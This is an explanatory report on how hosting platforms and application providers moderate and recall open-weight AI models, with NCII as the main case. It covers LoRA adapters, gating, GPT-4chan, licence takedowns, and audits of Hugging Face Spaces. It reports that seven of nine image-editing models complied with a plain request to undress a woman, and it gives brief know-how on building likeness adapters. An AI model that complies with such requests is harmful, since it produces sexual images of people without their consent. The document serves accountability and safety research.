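# Moderating and recalling AI models: the duties of hosting platforms and application providers

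## How an open model reaches its users

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, other people can download and run. People usually find these models on a hosting platform, a service such as Hugging Face, Civitai or GitHub where third parties upload models for others to download or run. Others use the same models without visiting the platform, through an application provider, which is a company or person that builds a model into a product and offers it to users.

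Some models prove harmful after release. One well-documented harm is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. A developer who has released a model's weights cannot take them back, which raises the question of what duties the platform and the application provider have. In July 2024 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, proposed two measures in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang. The first is moderation, in which the platform reviews, labels, restricts, hides or removes models that others uploaded. The second is to set in advance the conditions for a recall, a step to end the use of a model that others already have. How much either can achieve depends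 on the route a model takes to its users, and on who along that route can see what is happening and stop it.

### Weights, adapters and other derivatives

A developer trains a model by running it over many examples and adjusting its weights until the outputs are right. The weights are numbers stored in files, and anyone with the files, a suitable computer and some freely available code can run the model. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) explain in *Deepfakes on Demand* that people can reach a closed model only through a website or programming interface that the developer controls, whereas they can run and change an open model on a local device without the developer's oversight. However, Srikumar and colleagues note that the most advanced open models typically carry licence restrictions, for example on the size of the user base, age or location.

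Anyone who holds the weights can make a derivative, a model made from another one. The classic method is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning an image model used to be expensive and hard to control, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA) made it cheap. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in W, the table of weights in one layer of the original model. LoRA leaves W unchanged and learns a correction, the product of two thin tables B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it holds 9 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the correction needs only 96,000, about one per cent as many.

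An adapter is the small file that holds B and A for each layer. It does nothing until someone loads it together with the base model. Hawkins and colleagues found that a user needs as few as 20 images, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes to make an adapter that reproduces a particular person's likeness.

Other derivatives involve no training. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. People also merge models and adapters. For *Apex Consistency LoRAs Merge* on Hugging Face, ApexArtist combined adapters from three other makers for the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 and then compressed the result. Some uploads are plain copies. Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-Edit-2511* contains the same editor's unmodified weights under a different account. If a platform takes down one page, the model may therefore still be available on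 another.

### One image model, from developer to user

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*, a text-to-image generator with 12 billion weights, is a good example of this route. Before releasing it in August 2024, the company controlled the training data, the tests and the decision to publish. Afterwards, its remaining controls were the licence and gating, which means that users must identify themselves, accept terms or win approval before they can download. On Hugging Face, a visitor has to log in, agree to share contact information and accept a non-commercial licence and an acceptable use policy. Anyone who has not done so sees the notice "You can list files but not access them" on Black Forest Labs' page. The terms apply to the model and its derivatives, and they forbid harassment and the creation of non-consensual nudity, among other things.

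So the developer can learn who asked for the files, but it cannot see what they make with them. If it finds out about a breach, it has to pursue the person through the licence. Srikumar and colleagues note that typically only the rightsholder or a delegated agent can enforce a licence.

The next actor is the platform. Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, a folder with a version history, usually with a model card that describes what the model is for and where it fails. Its staff can see every public upload, the account behind it and a download count. FLUX.1 dev had 619,718 downloads in one month, according to a copy of its page from July 2026. Staff can restrict access to a repository, hide it or delete it. They can also see some of the models derived from it, because the model's page lists those whose uploaders declared which base model they started from. In October 2024, about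 two months after the release, Black Forest Labs' page for FLUX.1 dev listed 6,168 adapters, 214 fine-tuned versions, 13 quantized versions and 2 merges.

The scale of Hugging Face makes close inspection hard. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that in July 2026 the site had over 2.9 million models, nearly a million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, which are small applications that let visitors use a model in the browser. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) counted 3,030,698 public models created up to 2 September 2026. They found a model card for 66.4 per cent of them, but checked only that the file existed. For a large share of the models, a reviewer would have little more to go on than a name and some files. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* now gives the totals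 as over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million Spaces.

Suppose someone downloads FLUX.1 dev and trains an adapter on 20 photographs of an actress on a home computer. Neither Black Forest Labs nor Hugging Face sees this happen. Hugging Face can see the adapter only if the maker uploads it, and the maker may leave its purpose off the model card. The maker can later delete the upload, but neither the maker nor the platform can recall copies that other people have already saved. Other derivative makers only widen access. For example, labuji offers a quantized version, *FLUX.1-dev-gguf*, for local use and says that the original licence terms still apply, which leaves compliance to whoever downloads it.

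An application provider may then let users prompt the model, with or without an adapter, through a text box. The provider might rent the model from one of the outside services named on the developer's page (Replicate, fal.ai and Mystic), or write a Space. Unlike the developer, the provider runs code that every request passes through. Bouchaud and Semenzin reproduce the logic of one Space with a filter. The Space sends the user's prompt to the model, checks the finished image for explicit content before returning it, and shows a message suggesting another idea if it finds any.

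The same researchers showed how much a provider can see by setting up their own image-editing Spaces. For a week they logged what visitors typed and returned an error message every time, so no images were generated. Any provider of a hosted application could log requests and refuse all of them, or only those it judged abusive.

The application gives its user a picture, but a user with a good graphics card can also skip the application and run FLUX.1 dev at home with software such as ComfyUI or Draw Things. Hawkins and colleagues observe that filters are often ineffective for open models because users can run the models themselves.

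### Downloaded files and hosted inference

Inference means running a trained model to get an output. In hosted inference, the model runs on machines the platform owns or rents, and the user never holds the weights. If the platform stops running the model, everyone who relied on that service loses it at once. If users download the model instead, the platform can only stop further downloads.

Both routes often start from the same page. Besides the files, Hugging Face offers Spaces, some of which run on graphics processors that it lends out on demand, and paid access to models run by outside companies. In September 2025, Hugging Face's *Documentation* reported that users could call over 200,000 models through more than ten such partners. These are a small fraction of the models the platform stores, but they presumably include many of the popular ones.

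In 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models that recreate the likeness of real people. The ban stopped Civitai from supplying the models but could not remove the copies users already had. Users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

The other episode concerns Civitai's image generator. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, a contractor named OctoML received the prompts that Civitai's users typed and generated the images on Amazon's servers. OctoML's executives said that some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML knew this because it ran the generator, whereas the developer of a downloaded model could not have known. Civitai, OctoML or Amazon could have cut off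 the service.

The share of total use that runs through hosted services therefore matters, but nobody seems to have measured it. Partnership on AI acknowledges that it is unclear how far users prefer cloud versions to running models locally, given the hardware and expertise that local use requires. For undressing tools, Bouchaud and Semenzin state that users typically rely on cloud services, but they cite no measurement. If they are right, platforms and application providers can act against more of the harm than the phrase "open weights" suggests.

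Platforms also differ in which of the two routes they offer. Srikumar and colleagues write that GitHub "shares components", Civitai "enables inference" and Hugging Face "does both". GitHub mainly hosts code. In 2024, GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* counted some 1.6 million repositories across the layers of AI software, from programming frameworks such as PyTorch to a few models such as Grok.

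Civitai is closer to a social network for image models. It had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors in November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Members post models and pictures, and they can offer a bounty to whoever makes the adapter or image they want. Bounties are paid in a site currency that costs a dollar per 1,000 units.

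Civitai lets members download models as well as run them, and the adapters that Hawkins and colleagues studied there were all public downloads. It also had a training studio by November 2026, judging by Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of the site's announcements. One company can thus store a derivative model, pay for its creation in the site's own currency, help someone train it and run it for the public. A company that only stores files can argue that it cannot see what people do with them, but that argument does not hold for Civitai's other services.

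### The Partnership on AI's 15 measures

The Partnership on AI and GitHub held a workshop on 11 April 2024 with people from industry, academia and civil society. Srikumar and colleagues used the discussion to describe a chain of eight kinds of actors: compute and cloud providers, data providers, developers of open models, hosting services, people who adapt models, application developers, distribution platforms such as Facebook or Apple's App Store, and users. Testing and evaluation firms also take part at several stages. Srikumar and colleagues note that the chain is a simplification, because steps repeat or run in parallel and one company often has several roles.

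Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) illustrates how the duties divide. Developers can screen training data, and those who adapt a model can help with filters. Hosting services can enforce their policies against models tailored to make such images. Application developers can add detection and a way for users to report abuse, and social media companies can limit the spread.

They group 15 measures under three headings (prevent, detect and respond) and assign each measure to one or more actors. The table's "derivative makers" are the actors they call model adapters.

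| Measure | Main actors | Supporting actors |
|---|---|---|
| **Prevent** | | |
| Source and filter training data responsibly | Developers | Derivative makers |
| Evaluate safety and misuse, internally and externally | Developers | Derivative makers, application developers |
| Disclose AI-generated content | Developers, application developers | |
| Give guidance and tools for downstream use | Developers | Derivative makers |
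| Publish a responsible AI licence | Developers | |
| Moderate hosted models clearly and consistently | Hosting services | |
| Add safety measures for the specific use | Derivative makers, application developers | |
| Release in stages | Developers | |
| Build durable safeguards into the model | Developers | Derivative makers |
| Add digital signatures or fingerprints | Developers | |
| **Detect** | | |
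| Monitor misuse, unintended use and feedback | Developers, application developers | Derivative makers, hosting services |
| Set up incident reporting channels | Developers, hosting services, application developers | Derivative makers |
| **Respond** | | |
| Enforce consequences for policy violations | Hosting services, application developers | |
| Establish decommissioning and incident response policies | Developers, hosting services | Derivative makers |
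| Adopt transparency reporting standards | Developers, hosting services, application developers | |

The Partnership calls the assignment an "initial workshop consensus", and it is not binding. The acknowledgements, which are not exhaustive, name four people from GitHub and none from Hugging Face or Civitai. GitHub is a hosting platform, so it had a stake in the outcome.

Of the 15 measures, only moderation falls to hosting services alone. They "could establish a structured process for ongoing moderation", which covers receiving and reviewing reports, acting on violations and, optionally for some models, reviewing them before upload. The wording is stronger for decommissioning, where developers and hosting services "should establish decommissioning policies to recall a model", including criteria for when to stop hosting it or change its licence. However, once the weights are released, the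 original developers "will in effect be unable to decommission AI systems that others build".

The decommissioning measure doesn't list application developers, even as supporting actors. Its title mentions incident response, but the text under it has nothing specific on the subject; the Partnership mentions incident response processes for application developers under safety measures for the specific use. Leaving application developers out of the decommissioning measure is odd, because an application provider that runs a harmful model in its own service can switch it off the same day without help from the developer or the platform. For users of that service, this is closer to a real recall than anything the developer or the platform can do about a downloaded file.

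## What it means to moderate a model

Platforms reviewed, restricted and removed posts and videos long before they did the same with models. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* treats both kinds of upload alike, defining "Content" to cover text and images as well as code and software. The company once tried to separate them. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, found from archived copies of its rules that in August 2022 Hugging Face had guidelines for "human" content such as comments, but for "technical" content such as models, it only asked the public for feedback. In June 2023 it dropped the distinction and wrote one list of prohibitions for everything.

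In practice, moderating a model is very different from moderating a post. A moderator can usually judge a post by looking at it, because the harm comes from its words or picture, and deleting the post removes them from the site. Nobody can tell what a model does by reading its weights, and any harm comes later, from what someone prompts it to produce, often on another computer.

According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a report about a comment goes to the moderation team, whereas a report about a repository opens a public discussion. A public thread works well for arguing about a biased model, but if a woman uses one to complain about an adapter that reproduces her face, she leads more people to it. She can also email the company's safety team, as its head of communications pointed out in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

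### A model as content and as a tool

The political scientist Gorwa and the legal scholar Veale argue that models are hard to moderate because they both contain content and work as tools.

Generative models memorise some of their training data. Researchers test for this by prompting a model with a phrase from the data and checking whether it continues with the words that came next. By this test, GPT-J, an open language model, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data. Gorwa and Veale argue that if a simple prompt makes a model produce an illegal or copyrighted text, the model is like a compressed file that everyone knows how to unpack, and hosting it amounts to hosting the text. But the platform often cannot see the training data, so a reviewer would have to guess which prompt produces the text.

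A model can also produce material that was never in its training data but expresses the same ideas, which Gorwa and Veale call semantic reconstruction. It may paint in a living artist's style, imitate someone's voice saying things they never said, or combine facts from several websites into a biography. Even the full training data would not show a reviewer the problem, because it arises only when the model combines the pieces. It is also unclear which of these outputs are wrong. For example, courts have yet to decide how close an imitation has to be to infringe copyright.

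A model has many uses, and its maker foresees only some of them. Gorwa and Veale describe three things a moderator could judge a model by. The first is its intended use, which the moderator can easily read off the title and model card, though an uploader with bad intentions can leave the card blank. The second is past misuse, which requires someone to watch what people do with the model away from the platform. The third is potential use, which requires the moderator to predict what people could do with the model's capabilities. This standard is the most protective, but applied literally, it would rule out almost any good image generator.

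The moderation of models of real people's faces depends heavily on whether a platform considers intended or potential use. Hugging Face bans sexual content created without consent, but as 404 Media points out, a model of someone's likeness makes sexual images only if a user asks for them. The uploader can call the model fan art if the platform considers its intended use, but the model should be removed if the platform considers its potential use.

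The argument is strongest for general-purpose models. Much of what moderators deal with is far narrower. An adapter built to undress people has hardly any other use, and its name often reveals its purpose. Gorwa and Veale themselves suggest that platforms scan model descriptions for keywords, train classifiers to flag suspicious uploads and hire staff to look for them. These steps would catch careless uploaders, but others already use coded names to hide whom a model depicts.

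### Measures from mild to severe

Gorwa and Veale found that platforms hesitate to remove models that might have a good use and prefer milder steps. Hugging Face has said its options are to lower a model's visibility, ask the uploader to make it private, gate it or disable access to it. The table also includes milder and stricter measures.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
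| Demanding documentation, such as a disclaimer or a list of known faults | Careless use by people who read it | All deliberate misuse |
| Labelling, for example as "not for all audiences" | Unwanted encounters with the model | Search, download and use |
| Unranking, or lowering a model in search and recommendations | Chance discovery | Direct links, including those on other sites |
| Gating | Anonymous downloads | False identities, and copies that approved users pass on |
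| Switching off hosted inference | Use on the platform by people who lack the hardware or skill to run the model | Downloads, and inference on other services |
| Removing the model | New downloads from that page | Saved copies and re-uploads |
| Suspending the account | Further uploads from that account | New accounts, and everyone who already has the files |

How well gating works depends on who checks the applicants. Gorwa and Veale note that platforms do not verify the contact details people give, so gating may be little more than "friction theatre". Hugging Face did better with Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, when it admitted only people on a list of email addresses from Meta. Such a list works only if nobody on it shares the files. Meta had restricted the previous LLaMA model to researchers, but someone soon put it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

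Unranking a model matters less when users find it through other sites. 404 Media found that after Civitai banned models of real people, an archive site kept a page for each banned model, with sample images and links to copies on Hugging Face. Someone who follows one of those links bypasses Hugging Face's search.

Announcing a removal policy can also prompt people to download models while they still can. When Civitai tightened its rules on real people in 2023, one user wrote that they had spent an hour downloading every celebrity model on their list. In April 2024 Civitai introduced Vault, private storage that it said preserves access "even if your favorite resource is deleted from Civitai". Offering such storage weakens the platform's later removals.

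A suspended Hugging Face user loses access to all their models, datasets and Spaces, including the harmless ones, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms and comments on them. But Transformer reported that Hugging Face had not banned the prolific uploaders of deepfake models whose accounts Transformer's journalists reviewed. The Partnership on AI points out that enforcement relies on logins, so it affects uploaders more than downloaders. Someone who makes abusive images at home with a downloaded adapter may not have an account to suspend.

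### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face had to choose among these measures in June 2022, before it had a content policy. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, had created GPT-4chan by fine-tuning GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. He used the model to post more than 30,000 times on the same board. He also uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in the browser.

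Gorwa and Veale use the model's discussion page to reconstruct what followed. A graduate student reported trying the playground four times with harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he did not support the experiment. He would still let the model stay if Kilcher added disclaimers about its faults and switched off the playground and one-click deployment.

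The staff eventually blocked all access. An employee explained that they "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would limit the model to research. Some users objected. One wrote that "a model is a tool", and researchers could have used this one to study or detect toxic speech.

Delangue's conditions would have dealt with curious visitors, who posed the least risk, but left up the files that anyone would need to flood a forum with abuse. The block therefore better addressed the risk that worried the staff, although it did not affect copies downloaded in the first days. GPT-J and the 4chan dataset also remained public, so a skilled person could have recreated the model.

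Hugging Face left the page and its discussion online, where anyone can read the reasons for the decision. But a company with millions of models cannot debate each one like this, and few cases will get as much attention. Kilcher had publicised the model himself, senior researchers had criticised him, and the chief executive joined the discussion.

### Hugging Face's content policy

Hugging Face's current policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas first archived it in May 2026 and had recorded no change by its capture of 21 October 2026. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face calls clear violations of the policy or the law "Restricted Content", which is "subject to immediate action". ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* lists sexual content involving minors, non-consensual sexual content and the exposure of private information among the prohibitions.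 Hugging Face also bans malicious code, cryptomining and rewards for likes.

Hugging Face can remove content or disable access to it, and suspend or terminate the account. It can also lower the content's ranking, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026). ConductAtlas reports in *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* that the company has also reserved the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning develops.

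All three of Gorwa and Veale's standards appear in these rules. Hugging Face's ban on sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent" depends on past use and on how the content was made. The ban on code "designed to" damage systems depends on intention. Another clause covers potential use by requiring users, before they upload, to reduce the risk that people could use the content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists this clause under a heading about Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

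The emphasis on consent goes back to the 2023 revision. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* presented consent as a way to avoid enabling harm, both in what users see and in how other people represent them. Consent is a usable test for a model of one person's face, since the platform can ask whether that person agreed, but it helps much less with a model like GPT-4chan, which depicts nobody in particular.

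Hugging Face decides harder cases by judgement, considering where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes weighing the tensions in each context, with discussion open to staff and users. This approach is flexible, but uploaders cannot tell beforehand when a model that has been ranked lower will be removed. ConductAtlas found no notice periods, criteria for escalation or deadlines for resolving complaints about suspensions. In copyright disputes, however, the claimant has 14 US business days to take legal action after the uploader files a valid counter-notice.

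### Review after complaints and review before upload

A platform also needs a procedure for finding the models its rules apply to. The Partnership on AI describes two. In the basic one, the platform reviews a model it already hosts, typically after a complaint on a structured form. The reviewer checks whether the documentation is complete, the guidance on safe use is adequate, the documents show appropriate testing, and the model complies with the platform's policies and the law. In the alternative, the platform checks the documentation and guidance against a published checklist before it hosts the model. The Partnership proposes this only for models "meeting specific criteria", which it does not define.

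Neither procedure requires anyone to run the model, so a harmful model with good paperwork could pass. Many harmless models, such as student projects without paperwork, would fail if a platform checked every upload. By Mojica-Hanke and colleagues' count, requiring a model card for every upload would have stopped about a million of the models on Hugging Face.

The Partnership raises three objections to reviewing models before upload. Developers often publish many versions in quick succession, and each would have to wait. Some teams also work in the open from the first idea to the finished training run, so there is no single moment to review the model. Finally, the Partnership worries that the platform could become a publisher, which is responsible for what it chooses to publish. A neutral host stores what others upload and acts when it learns of a problem. Hosts' legal protection depends in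 part on what they know, and a platform that had approved a model would find it harder to say that it knew nothing about it.

That worry counts for less when the check is narrow. Civitai's 2023 rules already called for a human moderator to review new images made with any model whose uploader had marked it as representing a real person or a minor, before the images appeared on the site. But this review depended on uploaders marking their own models, and as Gorwa and Veale remark, people who make child abuse material are unlikely to tag their work for inspection. A platform could instead choose the models itself, for instance by their names, sample images or number of downloads.

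Reviewing after complaints avoids the delay, but it starts only once the model is in circulation and depends on someone noticing the harm and proving it. Gorwa and Veale observe that nobody has settled how much evidence should be enough. They suggest that platforms publish templates for "evidence packs", telling complainants what to submit to show what a model can do or how people have misused it elsewhere. For an adapter that generates images of a private person, a name and a few sample images ought to be enough. A claim that a language model gives dangerous chemical advice might need a laboratory to check it.

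### Licences as a ground for takedown

Platforms can also act when someone breaches a model's licence. Ordinary open-source licences mostly set conditions on copying and sharing, while responsible AI licences, such as the OpenRAIL family that Hugging Face has promoted, also set conditions on use. Under OpenRAIL, users may not predict health characteristics to price insurance, try to predict criminality, or make realistic depictions of people without saying they are artificial. Between late September 2022 and the end of January 2023, the share of Hugging Face repositories with an OpenRAIL licence rose from 0.54 to 9.81 per cent.

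Moderating models through their licenses appeals to platforms because they already know how to handle infringement. When a rightsholder complains that someone has copied a work without permission, the platform takes the copy down. If misusing a model ends the permission to use it, misuse becomes a kind of infringement. Hugging Face's 2023 policy accordingly banned content that violated "an applicable License".

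Enforcing a model's license is rarely straightforward. Breaches usually happen out of sight, unless the user uploads a derivative that plainly breaks the terms. The terms are also hard to apply. A moderator who finds an adapter for making nude pictures of an actress in a painterly style has to decide whether the pictures count as "realistic". A lawsuit costs money, and nothing obliges the rightsholder to bring one. For example, the developers of the face-swapping program deepfakes_faceswap wrote that it was not for "inappropriate content", but they had no duty to enforce this.

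A licence also cannot stop a developer from uploading a dangerous base model, because the developer writes the licence. The Partnership on AI adds that restrictions on use conflict with open-source norms and may drive users to less restricted models, which could reduce investment in the safest ones. Gorwa and Veale conclude that, when platforms have to enforce them, licences are "more expensive, less consistent, and more narrowly applicable forms of content moderation". Both publications suggest that platforms keep a list of licences with terms clear enough to enforce. Gorwa and Veale also doubt that Hugging Face should enforce licences without being asked.

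### Xi Jinping's voice and Joe Biden's

In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that made the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing and another named after Winnie-the-Pooh, a case that shows what can go wrong in moderation. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a co-founder of the company said one of the models was removed because it served "political purposes", which breached the licence of the separate voice-conversion software it relied on, and because it impersonated someone without consent, which broke Hugging Face's own rules. The software's licence prohibited "religious and political activities". Models that did essentially the same with President Biden's voice stayed online. A few weeks earlier, Hugging Face had confirmed that China was blocking its site.

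Hugging Face at first redacted the August 2023 takedown request. After journalists reported on a draft of Gorwa and Veale's paper, the company released part of the request and said that the rightsholder had sent it. If so, some of the difference is an innocent and normal result of reviewing only after complaints, since the rightsholder complained about Xi and nobody complained about Biden. But Hugging Face's own rule on impersonation protected Biden as much as Xi, and the company published no request for the Winnie-the-Pooh model. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether the Chinese government was involved.

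GitHub had received similar requests in 2021. An industry association in Beijing asked it to remove programs that imitated Xi's voice, saying they harmed China's "national honor and interest". GitHub seems to have refused to remove them worldwide, since many were still accessible from Europe when Gorwa and Veale checked. The outcomes may have differed partly because Chinese law gave GitHub no reason to act outside China, whereas a licence applies everywhere. An obscure clause in a software developer's licence could therefore lead to the removal of political satire in countries where it is legal.

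### GitHub's rules for dual-use code

GitHub's handling of hacking tools also raises questions about consistency. The site hosts Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to break into systems with their owners' permission. The toolkit includes EternalBlue, a set of Windows exploits that attackers used to spread the WannaCry ransomware. Yet in 2021 GitHub removed a researcher's demonstration code for four Microsoft Exchange flaws that hacking groups were already exploiting. Security researchers protested that publishing such code after a fix is released is normal practice. Some also suspected that Microsoft's ownership of GitHub influenced the decision.

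GitHub then consulted its users about a new rule. The draft would have banned malware that supported ongoing attacks. The final version, as it stood in 2023, covered attackers using GitHub's own servers to deliver malware, and GitHub could then restrict automated downloads while leaving the code available. This rule is easier to apply evenly than a test of purpose, because GitHub can observe traffic on its servers and need not decide what the code's author intended.

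GitHub applies different tests to different kinds of content. It bans code, scripts or instructions that facilitate terrorism, regardless of whose servers they run on. In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into nudes, under its guidelines against pornographic content. It left up the face-swapping program deepfakes_faceswap, but for a while required a login to download it. These two decisions are consistent if GitHub was judging by purpose, since people also use face-swapping for satire, while DeepNude had only one function. Enforcement was incomplete, and Gorwa and Veale still found several copies of DeepNude on GitHub in autumn 2023.

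If a hosting platform applied the malware rule to AI models, it would act against abuse of its hosted inference but leave the model files up. That could suit a general-purpose language model that defenders also need to study. It would do little about adapters made to depict private individuals. Publishing an exploit helps system owners find and repair the flaw, but publishing an adapter gives the woman it depicts no similar way to protect herself.

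## What audits of hosting platforms have found

Hugging Face and Civitai both have rules against sexual images of people who did not agree to them. Since 2025, researchers and journalists have checked what gets through despite these rules. Checking a public Space on Hugging Face is fairly straightforward, because anyone can read its code, send it a picture and look at what comes back. Downloadable models take longer to check because someone has to load and prompt each one, so auditors mostly rely on names, descriptions and sample images.

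### Filters in the code of popular Spaces

The fullest check of running tools is the AI Forensics study. On 25 June 2026 Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task. For each Space that outputs images or video, they had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code and judge whether its author had built in any check on inputs or outputs. Three per cent checked the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The sample came to nearly 500 Spaces, according to a US senator's letter published by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), so the 3 per cent would be about 15 Spaces. These typically relied on a filter that comes with the image model Stable Diffusion.

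A language model can misread code, for instance by overlooking a filter inside an imported library or one that an outside service applies after the Space passes on the request. Either mistake would make the Spaces look less protected than they are, and Bouchaud and Semenzin do not mention checking this part by hand. Even if GLM-5.2 had missed as many filters as it found, the share would rise only to 6 per cent.

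The researchers also could not tell from the code whether a model itself would refuse, since developers can train some refusals into the weights. So they tested the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest by default. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plain six-word request to undress her, and did not reword the request or use tricks to get around refusals. Seven complied. Stan (2026) points out in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

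The test was small, with one picture and one request given to nine models. It cannot show how often a given tool would refuse, and the two models that did not comply might have done so if the request had been worded differently. According to press reports, the test covered nine Spaces, but the study describes prompting the models that power them. If the researchers bypassed the Spaces, they also bypassed any filters there, though so few Spaces had filters that the result would probably have been much the same.

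Most of the tools were advertised as general image editors rather than undressing services, according to WIRED's coverage of the study. A moderator who relied on titles and model cards would have had no reason to examine them.

### A week of requests to a decoy

Bouchaud and Semenzin put up decoy Spaces to find out whether users of tools that can undress people mostly want something else, such as fixing old photographs. The Spaces returned an error to every visitor and collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages in a week. Google's model Gemma 4 sorted the requests so that the researchers had to read less of the material, and they checked a subset by hand.

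Gemma classed about 790 of the requests (73 per cent) as sexual. The rest were mundane, such as removing a background. Of the sexual requests, 83 per cent were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95 per cent of those people were women. The target was a minor in about 53 of the sexual requests (6.7 per cent). Celebrities and other recognisable people accounted for only 3.6 per cent of requests.

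Sorting errors affect the small shares much more than the large ones. It is usually obvious whether a request is sexual, but often guesswork whether the person in a photograph is 17 or 19. If Gemma wrongly marked 3 per cent of the sexual requests about adults as concerning minors, that alone would account for more than 20 of the 53. Bouchaud and Semenzin publish no error rate, so the figure for minors is best read as a few dozen requests, which is still alarming for a week's traffic to tools nobody had advertised.

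The decoy's results are harder to apply to ordinary use. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 per cent a lower bound because they did not brand their Spaces as sexual. That is reasonable in comparison with openly sexual Spaces, but less convincing for image editors in general. People whom ChatGPT has refused have a reason to try one unfamiliar Space after another, whereas people who want a background removed have many other places to go. The error message may also have raised the count, since disappointed visitors could reword their requests and send them again. The researchers kept no account names or network addresses, which protected visitors' privacy but means they cannot tell how many people sent the 1,081 requests. They also do not know how many of the pictures showed real people.

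The 73 per cent figure therefore describes requests to new, unfiltered image editors on Hugging Face, and the share on an established Space could be lower or higher. Whatever the exact share, the most important finding for moderation is that within a week, tools with no sexual branding attracted hundreds of requests to undress someone. Anyone who runs an open image editor without a filter should expect the same.

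A platform that screened for celebrities' names would miss nearly all of these requests, because few involve recognisable people and the visitor supplies the picture without needing to give a name.

### Hugging Face's reply and the researchers' answer

Hugging Face had not answered WIRED's questions when the magazine first published its story. It removed some pages promoting undressing services after WIRED contacted it, but WIRED could not tell whether its inquiry prompted the removals. The company's reply is known mainly from the senator's letter, which cites a later version of the story. Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools, said it was working on the problem, and said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

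Filtering a Space can be difficult because it is a program its author wrote, and the platform does not necessarily know which part handles the prompt or where the finished image appears. Bouchaud disagreed, telling WIRED that Hugging Face "can easily filter what is coming in and coming out of a system". IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes* reported that AI Forensics had recommended filtering both inputs and outputs at the platform level.

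On 5 August 2026 Bouchaud and Semenzin announced a prototype that avoids the problem. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a system that tests Spaces from outside. It checks whether the image a Space returns contains sexual content, which existing detectors can flag, and whether the face still matches the one in the original picture, which open-source face-recognition software can measure. Both checks are necessary to distinguish undressing from other adult content.

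Most Spaces make this easy. Of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces, 83 per cent use Gradio, a common framework for AI demonstrations that lets other programs send requests to almost any application built with it. The prototype found several Spaces that could undress people in images, so such tools were still on the site in August.

Even if Hugging Face is right about filtering, it could still use the prototype. Monitoring every request as it arrives requires access to the inside of each Space, whereas the prototype only needs to act like a visitor. Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge that some Spaces cannot be queried this way, that the threshold for a matching face is arbitrary, and that standard nudity detectors miss images that sexualise a clothed person. The method also misses images of celebrities that a tool generates without an input picture. Because they report no error rates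 and do not say how many Spaces they tested, their work shows that the method runs, but not that Hugging Face could safely delete Spaces on its results alone.

Seven of the nine top-ranked image editors would have failed this test in June, and deleting them all would take away tools that many people use for harmless editing. Hugging Face could instead require each author to add an output filter before the Space runs again.

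The senator was Margaret Wood Hassan, the committee's ranking member (its most senior member from the minority party). On 30 July 2026 she wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, and asked for a reply by 20 August. She asked how the company reviewed Spaces before they became public, how many it had found capable of making NCII, and how many it had removed. She also asked whether it had ever tried platform-wide filtering and, if so, what had prevented it, and how a person depicted in such an image could notify the company. Hugging Face does not appear to have published an answer, and a letter of this kind does not oblige it to.

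*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the study's findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reports of illegal online content. She did so four months before the European ban on nudification tools was due to apply. If Hugging Face changed its practice after that, its written rules did not reflect the change by late October.

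### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

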